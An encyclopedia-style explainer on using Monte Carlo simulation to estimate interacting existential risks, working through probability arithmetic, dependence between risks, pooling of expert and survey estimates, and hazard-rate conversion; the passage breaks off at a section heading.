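# Monte Carlo simulation of interacting existential risks

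## What a simulation of existential risks does

Monte Carlo simulation of existential risks estimates how likely humanity is to suffer a catastrophe from which it never recovers, when several such catastrophes are possible and may affect one another. A computer program generates simulated futures, often ten thousand or more, and uses random numbers to determine which catastrophes happen in each one, under rules and probabilities that a modeller has supplied. The estimate is the share of futures that contain a catastrophe, so if 1,270 of 10,000 do, it is 12.7%.

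The Monte Carlo method is much older than its use for studying existential risks. *Introduction to the Monte Carlo method*, a university course text, traces it to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who wanted to know his chances of winning at solitaire. He found the mathematics hard and reasoned that a computer could play the game many times and calculate the share of wins. His project was secret and needed a code name, so he and his colleagues John von Neumann and Nicholas Metropolis named it after the casino in Monaco. Statisticians had sometimes used random sampling well before Metropolis and Ulam published on it in 1949, according to *The Monte Carlo Method*, but drawing samples by hand was so laborious that the technique became practical only with computers.

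Existential risk is an awkward subject for Monte Carlo simulation because human history can't be replayed like a game of solitaire. In their survey of published estimates, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out that human extinction would be unprecedented and that the risk of it tends to arise where social, environmental and economic systems interact. Most studies nonetheless examine threats such as nuclear war and pandemics separately. A simulation of interacting risks is an attempt to model them together over the same century.

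### Existential risk, and three kinds of probability

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, described existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. A longer definition on the website *Existential Risk* covers the premature end of intelligent life that began on Earth and any drastic, lasting loss of that life's potential for a good future. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reproduces the definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, who lists three forms the loss could take: extinction, a collapse with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out.

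The word "premature" matters because humanity will go extinct eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, as Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, and estimating the chance of that doesn't require a model. An existential catastrophe must also be much worse than an ordinary disaster. A war could kill several million people and still leave humanity's long-term prospects intact. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies several million deaths under "catastrophic risk" and treats existential risk as a subset of it.

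Suppose two existential risks, A and B, have probabilities of 10% and 3% over a single century. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to check and don't represent any real hazard.

The 10% and the 3% are marginal probabilities, each the probability of one risk regardless of whether the other occurs. The joint probability is the probability that both A and B occur, and the total risk is the probability that at least one does. To calculate either from the marginal probabilities, a modeller also has to specify how A and B are related. The simplest assumption is that they are independent, meaning that knowing whether B happened gives no information about whether A did. The joint probability is then the product of the marginals, 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

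### One future by hand, then ten thousand

To decide whether an event with probability *p* happens, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the number is below *p*, the event happens. A tenth of the interval from 0 to 1 lies below 0.10, so an event with a probability of 10% happens in about a tenth of the draws. In the lecture notes *Monte Carlo Methods*, Goodman (2002) gives this as the simplest sampling problem, and it takes two lines of code.

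Each simulated future, or scenario, takes two random draws in this example. Suppose the first is 0.62 and the second is 0.41. The first is above 0.10, so A does not happen, and the second is above 0.03, so B does not happen, and the century passes safely. In the next scenario the draws are 0.07 and 0.55, so A happens and B doesn't. One of the two simulated centuries was catastrophic, which gives an estimate of 50%, but two scenarios are far too few to give a useful estimate, so the simulation has to run many more. By the law of large numbers, the estimate approaches the true value as the number of independent scenarios grows.

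After 10,000 scenarios the counts should lie close to these:

| | B happens | B does not happen | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| A does not happen | 270 | 8,730 | 9,000 |
| All scenarios | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

About 30 scenarios contain both catastrophes. At least one occurs in 30 + 970 + 270 = 1,270 scenarios, so total risk is 12.7%. A real run would give slightly different figures, with perhaps 26 or 35 scenarios in the top left cell, because of sampling error, the random error from drawing a finite number of scenarios.

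Larger models repeat the same loop with more components. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes a run as drawing one sample from each sub-event's distribution, "subject to the chosen dependence model", and then calculating the outcome for the whole system. Repeating the run many times produces a distribution of outcomes. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the dependence model.

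Two risks are dependent if learning about one changes the probability of the other. The risks in the run above were independent, because the second random number was drawn without regard to the first. Suppose instead that A and B are both made more likely by some shared condition, such as a collapse of relations between the great powers, which risk analysts call a common cause. A still happens in 1,000 scenarios and B in 300, but now 100 scenarios contain both. B therefore happens in 10% of the scenarios with A, and in 200 of the other 9,000, or about 2.2%. Someone who learned that A had occurred would more than triple their estimate for B, from 3% to 10%.

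The total also falls, to 1,000 + 300 − 100 = 1,200 scenarios, or 12%. This is because the catastrophes now occur together more often, while each remains as common as before.

One number can express the strength of such a relation. Code each event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and take the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two columns of ones and zeros. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, give the formula:

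r = [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] / √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) × P(B)(1 − P(B))]

If the two events are independent, the numerator is zero, and so is the correlation. With 100 overlapping scenarios, the correlation is (0.010 − 0.003) / 0.0512, or about 0.14. That looks weak for a relation that tripled the chance of B, which shows how easy it is to misjudge correlations between rare events by eye. Ferson and colleagues note, though, that for a single pair of yes-or-no events, one such number captures the dependence completely.

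With more than two risks, the modeller needs a correlation for every pair, so ten risks require 45. The modeller usually records these in a correlation matrix, a square table with one row and one column per risk. Each cell holds the correlation between the risk in its row and the risk in its column, and the diagonal is all ones because every risk correlates perfectly with itself. A program cannot draw events directly from this matrix, so it commonly uses a copula, a function that joins separate marginal distributions into one joint distribution.

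### When a formula is enough

For A and B under independence, all this machinery is unnecessary. Humanity gets through the century only if it escapes A, with probability 0.90, and also escapes B, with probability 0.97. So:

total risk = 1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.03) = 1 − 0.873 = 0.127

The formula gives exactly 12.7% without using random numbers, so the simulation only added sampling error. Goodman calls Monte Carlo methods "the last resort" because they usually need a lot of computation and are inaccurate, and advises looking for a deterministic calculation first. A simulation would still be unnecessary with ten independent risks, since the formula would only gain eight more factors. The same is true if A and B have one known overlap, which takes a single subtraction.

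Simulation becomes useful when the inputs are themselves uncertain. Suppose the modeller thinks A's probability is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. Total risk is then either 7.85% or 17.55%. The average is still 12.7%, but the spread is now part of the answer. This is easy to work out by hand for two values of one input, but hard for a continuous range of values for each of a dozen inputs. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* models a catastrophe from misaligned AI as a chain of six probabilities. It fits a distribution to the spread of expert opinion on each one, then uses Monte Carlo sampling to calculate the resulting spread in the overall risk.

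Another reason to simulate is that the order of events changes what can follow. If A causes extinction in 2060, nobody is left for B to harm in 2080. If A causes a collapse, it may leave the survivors far more exposed to B. A program that steps through the century year by year can keep track of this, while the number of exact formulas needed to cover such histories grows quickly.

The number of possible combinations also doubles with each yes-or-no risk added. Two risks can combine in four ways, as in the table above, ten in 1,024 ways, and twenty in more than a million. If the risks depend on one another, each combination may need its own probability. Goodman gives an example of the general problem, which mathematicians call the curse of dimensionality. Covering ten variables with twenty points each takes about 10 trillion calculations, while random sampling might reach the same accuracy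 with a million.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, lists as a drawback of Monte Carlo simulation that it tends to play down risks of low probability and high consequence. This matters more for existential risks than in most fields. It happens partly because a sample can miss rare events. B occurs in about 300 of 10,000 scenarios, which is plenty, but a risk of one in a billion, the smallest in Ord's table of estimates, would almost certainly not occur in any of them. A careless reader would then mistake the zero in the output for a real estimate of the risk.

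### What people want to know from such a model

People who simulate existential risks usually want the total risk first. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at roughly one in six, and the chance from AI alone at one in ten. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported these figures to general readers. They are his considered judgements, whereas a simulation would try to derive the total from the individual risks and account explicitly for their overlaps. The encyclopedia entry *total existential risk* notes that a technology can add to the risk and also bring humanity closer to realizing its potential, with AI as the obvious example. A count of catastrophes leaves out that benefit.

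Others care more about several catastrophes happening together. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio* projects 19 economic indicators to 2075 to study the possibility that shocks superimpose and multiply. For A and B, the relevant quantity is the joint probability, which dependence affects far more than it affects the total. The overlap from a common cause lowered total risk only from 12.7% to 12%, but it raised the joint probability from 0.3% to 1%.

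A 10% risk spread evenly over a hundred years and a 10% risk that falls almost entirely in the next twenty produce the same total for the century, but the second is much more urgent. The two-draw model of A and B has no dates, so it can't represent this difference in timing.

Another practical question is which risk to reduce first. Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked participants in an experiment to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. Surviving the century means surviving every risk, so the survival probabilities multiply, and an extra percentage point helps most when added to the lowest of them. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% improves overall survival more than doubling the 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% is 3.6% and 4% × 80% is 3.2%. The participants spread their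 budget more evenly than they should have.

The effect is small for risks as mild as A and B. Cutting A by one percentage point lowers total risk by 0.97 points, and cutting B by one point lowers it by 0.90. In discussion of the study, Elga accepted that the difference is modest once survival probabilities exceed 90%. For risks of that size, the combined reduction is very nearly the sum of the separate reductions, so it makes sense to fund whichever costs least per percentage point. But this reasoning depends on the risks being independent. If a common cause drives both A and B, the best use of money may be to reduce that cause, which a list of separate risks would leave out.

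### Two doubts

Each of these answers relies on the dependence the modeller assumed, and it is often hard to say where that assumption came from. Ferson and colleagues write that analysts usually specify the marginal probabilities first, then the dependence between them. They say the second step has had much less attention, and even analysts who know it matters sometimes skip it because they lack data. In engineering the omission can be serious, because common-cause failures often outnumber the random failures of separate parts. For existential risks, there is no record of joint failures to learn from. The AI model with six inputs treats its estimates as independent, although its builders say the true covariances are probably not zero.

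The other, deeper doubt is whether 12.7%, or any such figure, is a meaningful probability at all. Beard and colleagues distinguish probability as a frequency in past observations from probability as a degree of belief. No frequency exists for extinction, so a simulation's output is a degree of belief calculated from other degrees of belief, and running more scenarios adds no evidence about the world. The inputs can also vary widely. Beard and colleagues cite two published estimates of the risk that influenza research sets off a global pandemic. The estimates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, though both used the same simple model.

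Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that when an expert calculates the probability of an outcome, the result is the probability assuming the expert's argument is sound. The estimate becomes suspect when the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the estimate itself. If a model puts the chance of two catastrophes occurring together at one in a million, but there is a one in a hundred chance that the modeller got the dependence between them badly wrong, the chance of that error matters far more than the model's estimate.

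## Defining the events and setting their probabilities

Risks A and B and their probabilities of 10% and 3% were made up. Building a real model requires defining each event before assigning it a probability, because the same figure can describe very different things.

Estimates for AI are easy to misuse because similar probabilities have been given for different events and time periods. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years. In October 2024, forecasters from the group Samotsvety gave the same 10% to AI directly killing more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. In late 2025, a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which counted a million deaths or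 $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

All four estimates could be entered in a spreadsheet as "AI: 10%", but Hubinger's implies a far greater danger than Ord's, and the 2025 panel's could be correct even if AI killed nobody and only cost a great deal of money.

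### What counts as the event, and by when

Extinction is the narrowest event to model and the easiest to define. A model of existential catastrophe must also include other permanent losses, and two forecasters who expect the same future may still disagree about whether a loss is permanent. The usual survey question for AI researchers covers both, with the wording "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". If a modeller combines the answers with a nuclear forecast that covers only extinction, the total is neither the probability of extinction nor the probability of existential catastrophe.

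Definitions get looser below that level. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one threshold for a global catastrophe of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population, now around 800 million people. A single label can also cover several events. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* says it is unclear whether Ord's "unaligned AI" includes systems that faithfully obey a malicious owner or that destabilise nuclear strategy as a side effect.

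Defining the period matters as much as defining the event. Ord's estimates cover a hundred years and Samotsvety's cover ten, but the survey question sets no time limit, so some respondents may have had this century in mind and others the whole future.

### Categories that overlap

Samotsvety's forecasters covered sixteen kinds of catastrophe and let one event count under several. For example, an AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war counts under "AI", "biological weapons" and "WW3", and presumably under "war", which is also on the list.

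Under this rule, forecasters don't have to name one main cause, but adding up their probabilities is misleading. The sixteen probabilities sum to about 98%, but this doesn't mean disaster is nearly certain. If the categories were independent, the chance of at least one would be 66%. But a third world war is a kind of war, and dropping the duplicate lowers the figure to 61%. Even that is probably too high, because the remaining categories also overlap.

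The forecasters had trouble with the boundaries between events. One counted deaths from AI-powered wars as deaths from AI, while another wasn't sure whether to. The first gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. That comes to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, which matches the highest of the six answers on AI.

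A modeller can handle overlap between categories in two ways. One is to assign each event to a single category, for example by whatever started it, and lower the forecasters' probabilities to match. The other is to keep the overlapping labels and accept that they are correlated by definition, because one war fought with AI-designed pathogens sets three labels to 1 at once. In that case, any correlation the modeller adds for common causes has to exclude the correlation that the overlapping labels already create.

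### Extinction happens only once

About 30 of the 10,000 simulated futures contained both A and B. If both events are human extinction, this looks impossible.

It makes sense if "both occur" means that both *would have* occurred. In those futures, either A or B alone would have ended humanity. The 10% is then the chance that A would end humanity if it were the only danger, and the total is still 12.7%.

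Most people surveyed about the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 would probably give the chance that AI causes it before anything else does. Only one risk can be the first to cause extinction, so these probabilities add, and the total for A and B would be 13%. Statisticians who study competing causes of death call these crude probabilities. A net probability is the chance that a cause would be fatal if it were the only one. The difference is trivial for A and B, but risks of 50% and 40% give a total of 70% if the figures are net and 90% if they are crude.

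Alternatively, A and B can be catastrophes that humanity may survive. Both can then happen, one after the other, and the model treats extinction as a further outcome. This fits the research on interacting risks better. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds that many of the hazards people discuss are unlikely to wipe out humanity alone and may be more dangerous in combination. For instance, a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. The model then also needs the probability that a catastrophe, or a pair of them, leads to extinction, and there is even less evidence about that than about the catastrophes themselves.

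### Probabilities from the past

Only natural hazards have a long enough record to be much use in estimating the probability of extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years. If natural hazards had a 1 in 87,000 chance of causing its extinction each year, the chance of surviving that long would be (1 − 1/87,000)^200,000, or about 10%. A higher rate would make survival even less likely, so 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.11% a century, is a reasonable upper bound.

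The genus *Homo* is much older, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) used its record to put the annual risk below 1 in 870,000. Both figures are upper bounds, so a modeller who enters either one as a best guess will overstate the risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that early humans did not depend on the fragile systems of modern civilisation, with which a natural hazard could now interact. The figures may therefore miss such interactions, which is a serious gap for a simulation of interacting risks.

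There is more data on smaller disasters, but turning it into a probability still takes judgement. Samotsvety's forecasters wanted to estimate the chance of a solar storm as large as the one in 1859. The analyst David Roodman had fitted a curve to recent storms and got 0.7% a decade. If the 165 years without another such storm instead imply an even chance of one in the next 165, the chance is 4.1% a decade. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary storm and one imaginary year without a storm to the record, gives 11.3%. The three methods differ by a factor of 16, and the forecasters still had to guess the chance that such a storm would kill a million people, which they put between 0.01% and 10%.

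### Ord's table

For human-made risks there is no comparable record, so modellers turn to judgement. Ord's table from 2020 is the best-known set of estimates that covers every major cause, and these are its main entries:

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
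| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

If the listed causes are independent, their combined probability is 17.8%, compared with Ord's overall estimate of one in six (16.7%). Rounding could explain the difference. AI makes up more than half of the total, so the results of a simulation that uses this table depend mostly on Ord's AI estimate, which he made before ChatGPT existed.

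The entry for unforeseen risks is easy to leave out of a program. But Ord rated these risks as high as engineered pandemics, and Samotsvety's forecasters gave "the unexpected" 21%, nearly as much as war. If they are right, a model that contains only named risks will underestimate the total risk.

Ord wrote that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even that range surprisingly precise for such a topic. The disagreement is wider for engineered pandemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 with a 2017 paper in which Snyder-Beattie and Millett judged full extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely but possible.

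### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, put similar questions to many people at once. Some were experts on the risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. The tournament counted the death of a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives these medians for events by 2100:

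| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives an estimate of how likely the group thinks a catastrophe is to end in extinction. The result is about 30% for the experts and 11% for the superforecasters. A simulation needs this extra input if it includes survivable catastrophes. The estimate is crude because it is a ratio of two medians, but few other sources offer one.

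The groups also disagreed with Ord about which risks are worst. In figures that a reader posted under the institute's announcement, superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, which makes nuclear war about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord estimated the wider category of existential catastrophe, and thought engineered pandemics 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe. Changing the source of the inputs could therefore reverse the recommendations drawn from a model built to show where money would do most good.

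There are reasons to doubt both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions. The format of a question may also matter. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the answers by about six orders of magnitude. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants. The size of that effect is unknown, but even a far smaller one would outweigh most other choices in a model.

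### Surveys of AI researchers

AI is the largest contributor to most totals, so its probability should be based on the most recent evidence. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. On the question about extinction or severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

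AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About a tenth of the 19,874 people invited replied. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it sampled from. The answers also predate AI developments in 2025 and 2026.

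Surveys since then have been smaller. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, others called the risk low, and some said too little is known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

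Survey estimates can depend more on who answers than on when they answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began, and attributes much of the gap to the kind of person who attends. The AI Impacts survey is a better input than any of these polls because it is larger and has a defined sampling frame, but a modeller should label it as opinion from 2024.

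### Converting to a yearly rate

A model that runs year by year needs a hazard rate, the probability that an event occurs in a given year if it has not yet occurred. Suppose a risk is 10% over a century and the hazard rate *h* never changes. Humanity escapes for a hundred years with probability (1 − h)^100, and this must equal 0.90. So:

h = 1 − 0.90^(1/100) = 0.00105, or about 0.105% a year

Dividing a risk of 10% per century by 100 gives 0.1% per year, which is nearly right. Division becomes less accurate as the risk grows. A risk of 50% per century requires a yearly risk of 0.69%, but division gives 0.5%.

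The same formula converts estimates with different deadlines to a common time period. The tournament's experts gave a 6% probability of extinction over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. If the hazard rate is constant, this equals 0.079% a year, or 7.6% over a century, which can be compared with other 100-year estimates.

Extending a short forecast to a longer period is riskier. If Hubinger's 10% for one decade held constant for ten decades, the total would be 1 − 0.90^10, or 65%, but his estimate doesn't imply that the danger would stay the same for a century. A constant rate suits asteroids because they are equally likely to arrive in any decade. The risk from a new technology may peak within a few years and then fall if people learn to control it. The AI Impacts question has no end date, so no formula can give a yearly rate for it.

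### Why the mean matters more than the median

A modeller who is unsure of a probability can enter a range. For risks that might be off by a factor of ten, a common choice is the lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Suppose it has a 90% range of 0.1% to 10%, meaning that a twentieth of the draws fall below the range and a twentieth above it. The median is halfway between the ends on the logarithmic scale, at 1%. The mean is much higher:

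σ = ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40

mean = 1% × e^(σ²/2) = 1% × 2.66, or about 2.7%

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 95th percentile.

When an event's probability is uncertain, the mean of its possible values determines how often the event happens across all scenarios. If the probability is 0.1% in 1,000 scenarios, 1% in another 1,000 and 10% in a third 1,000, the event happens about 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 times. That is 3.7% of the 3,000 scenarios, which is the average of the three values. Summarising the input as "about 1%" would understate the total by a factor of nearly four.

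The mean therefore depends heavily on the upper end of the range. In the lognormal example, the 5% of draws above 10% supply about 40% of the mean. Halving the lower bound to 0.05% and doubling the upper bound to 20% leaves the median at 1% but raises the mean to about 4.6%. That figure assumes the program caps every draw at 100%, which is necessary because a lognormal has no upper limit. Even with the original range, about one draw in 2,000 exceeds 100% before capping.

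When the probabilities of several risks are uncertain, using their means in the formula for independent risks gives the right total only if the modeller's doubts about each risk are unrelated. Tournament participants who gave high answers on AI tended to give high answers on the other risks too, so these doubts may be related.

### Pooling the experts

Samotsvety's six answers on AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group combined them with the geometric mean of odds. To do this, convert each probability *p* to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the six odds together, take the sixth root, and convert the result back to a probability. The answer is 9.7%. Other methods give quite different inputs from the same six people, and the last column shows the effect on a total that includes one other, independent risk of 3%:

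| Method | Probability for AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 19.8% |
| Median | 13.0% | 15.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.7% | 12.4% |

The arithmetic mean treats the six forecasts as rival theories, each equally likely to be right. A simulation that picked one of them at random for each scenario would also give a probability of 17.3%. The drawback is that one high forecast can set a floor under the mean. The forecast of 40% contributes 6.7 percentage points, whatever the other five are.

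The geometric mean of odds has the opposite weakness. If the forecaster who said 1% had said 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would barely move, from 17.3% to 17.2%, but the geometric estimate would fall from 9.7% to 3.3%. A single answer of zero would make it zero. The median resists extreme answers at both ends but ignores how extreme they are.

The choice between the geometric mean of odds and the arithmetic mean depends on why the experts disagree. If each has seen different evidence, a compromise such as the geometric mean of odds is sensible. If they hold incompatible views of how AI will develop, some of them are wrong, and the arithmetic mean keeps the possibility that the pessimists are right. The disagreement over AI looks more like the second case, which favours the arithmetic mean, though a careful modeller would run both. In a small panel, one person's answer can change the result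 as much as the choice of method. Samotsvety's detailed answers on a third world war pool to 15%, while its summary table has 12%, and a single extra answer of 5% would account for the difference.

The result of a large survey can depend on how the answers are pooled. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the median doubled but the mean rose by only about two points. The commentator Richard Hanania gives the 2024 quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, which is a wide spread. A modeller who enters the median of 10% as a fixed value discards that spread and uses a lower probability than the 18.3% average from drawing respondents at random.

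Adding more answers to a pool helps only if they are independent judgements. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published polls of experts. If so, pooling their answers with those of AI researchers would count some opinions twice.

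## Choosing how the risks depend on one another

Once each risk has a probability, the modeller has to decide how the risks are related. Modellers usually call this "correlation", but the word covers several different relations. Some raise total risk and others lower it, so a modeller who specifies only a coefficient can get the direction of the effect wrong.

### Four relations behind one word

Hostility between great powers is a common cause of several risks. It could make nuclear war more likely and push governments to develop biological weapons or deploy AI systems before they are safe, without any one catastrophe causing another. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a May 2023 essay about AI that can match people at most work, gives a similar role to competition between developers. Among futures that contain an AI catastrophe, it puts the chance of a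 very fast jump in AI capabilities at 50% under intense competition and 30% under mild competition. Its figures also imply that the chance of the AI being misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers didn't intend, is 69% under intense competition and 57% under mild competition.

Escalation means that one event causes another or makes it more likely. The EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* gives the example that climate change might raise international tensions and so set off a race to build AI. It defines a compound existential risk as one that arises from two or more distinct events, none of which has to be an existential risk alone. It illustrates the idea with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. Flights had been diverted to that airport after a terrorist attack at another one, and the congestion stopped planes from using separate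 routes for taxiing and take-off.

One event can also prevent another. Advanced AI might speed up vaccine development enough to stop a pandemic that would otherwise have been catastrophic, and a small disaster might frighten governments into preventing a larger one.

Shared ignorance links the estimates of different risks rather than the events themselves. For example, nobody knows how well the survivors of a global collapse could rebuild. If rebuilding is much harder than modellers suppose, their estimates of existential risk from supervolcanoes and from pandemics are both too low, even though eruptions and diseases are unrelated.

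### A fragile world

Take A and B again, with probabilities of 10% and 3%, and give them a common cause. Suppose the world has a 20% chance of being fragile this century and an 80% chance of being stable. In a fragile world, A has a probability of 30% and B of 11%. In a stable world, the figures are 5% and 1%. Within each kind of world the two risks are independent. The marginal probabilities stay where they were:

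A: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

B: 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.03

These are the expected counts in 10,000 scenarios:

| World | Scenarios | A happens | B happens | Both happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 2,000 | 600 | 220 | 66 | 754 |
| Stable | 8,000 | 400 | 80 | 4 | 476 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 70 | 1,230 |

The two catastrophes now occur together in 0.7% of scenarios instead of 0.3%, and total risk falls from 12.7% to 12.3%. Nearly all the double catastrophes happen in fragile worlds.

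If the marginals stay fixed, the total can only range from 10%, if B happens only alongside A, to 13%, if the two never happen together. For two risks of this size, the choice of dependence affects the total less than ordinary uncertainty about A's probability does. But it matters a great deal for deciding what to do. Eliminating B would lower total risk from 12.3% to 10%, while ensuring a stable world would lower it to just under 6%.

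The event correlation between A and B is (0.007 − 0.003) / 0.0512, or 0.08. It is small, even though fragility makes A six times as likely and B eleven times as likely, because most of the variation in outcomes is still due to chance. Even in a fragile world, A has a 70% chance of not happening and B has an 89% chance. Fragility has a correlation of 0.33 with A and 0.23 with B. Because only fragility connects the two risks, their correlation is the product of those numbers, 0.33 × 0.23 = 0.08.

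The rarity of B also limits the coefficient. Even if A happened in every one of the 300 scenarios with B, the correlation would reach only 0.53, because A would still happen 700 times without B. Someone used to a scale that runs up to 1 might round 0.08 down to zero, which would eliminate more than half of the double catastrophes. Conditional probabilities are harder to misread. Here, the probability of B is 3% overall and 7% once A has happened.

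Uncertainty about a fact that affects both risks produces the same arithmetic. Suppose instead that the modeller is 20% confident that rebuilding after a collapse is very hard. If it is, A has a 30% chance of being an existential catastrophe and B an 11% chance. If it isn't, the chances are 5% and 1%. Every number in the table stays the same, because the program draws a hidden condition at random in both cases and the code doesn't depend on what the condition means.

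Diplomacy might make a fragile world more stable, but no policy can change how hard rebuilding has always been. Research could find out how hard it is, or governments could prepare for the worse case by storing food and seeds. The total of 12.3% is an average of two answers, 37.7% and just under 6%, and only one of them can be right, so reporting both would be more honest. Drawing a separate random value for each uncertain input would make both extremes look rarer than they are.

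### When one event causes another

In the fragile world, dependence changed how the catastrophes overlapped but not how many there were. Escalation can add new ones. Suppose a great-power war has a probability of 20% this century. Humanity would survive the war itself, but the war would double the probability of B from 3% to 6%. B's marginal probability is then:

0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.036

The probability of B rises from 3% to 3.6%. If A is unrelated to the war, the probability of at least one of A and B rises from 12.7% to 13.2%.

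A correlation matrix can't represent this increase if the program holds every marginal probability fixed, as programs that use one normally do. If B stays at 3% overall, war can double the risk only if B has a probability of 2.5% in peace and 5% in war. The event correlation between the war and B is about 0.06 in both versions, so the same coefficient fits a model in which the war adds 60 catastrophes per 10,000 scenarios and a model in which it adds none.

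The right version depends on what the expert meant by 3%. If the expert assumed a peaceful century, the figure has to rise to 3.6% to allow for war. If the expert had already allowed for war, 3% is an average, and doubling it in the event of war would count the war's effect twice. Ord's estimates cover the whole century, including any wars, so the split into 2.5% and 5% suits them better. Adding escalation on top of them will probably overstate the risk.

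Correlation also doesn't show which risk affects the other. Preventing the war would lower the probability of B from 3.6% back to 3%, while preventing B would not change the probability of war, but a correlation matrix has the same number in both cells. The matrix omits timing too, and modeling it requires a simulation that runs year by year.

### When one event prevents another

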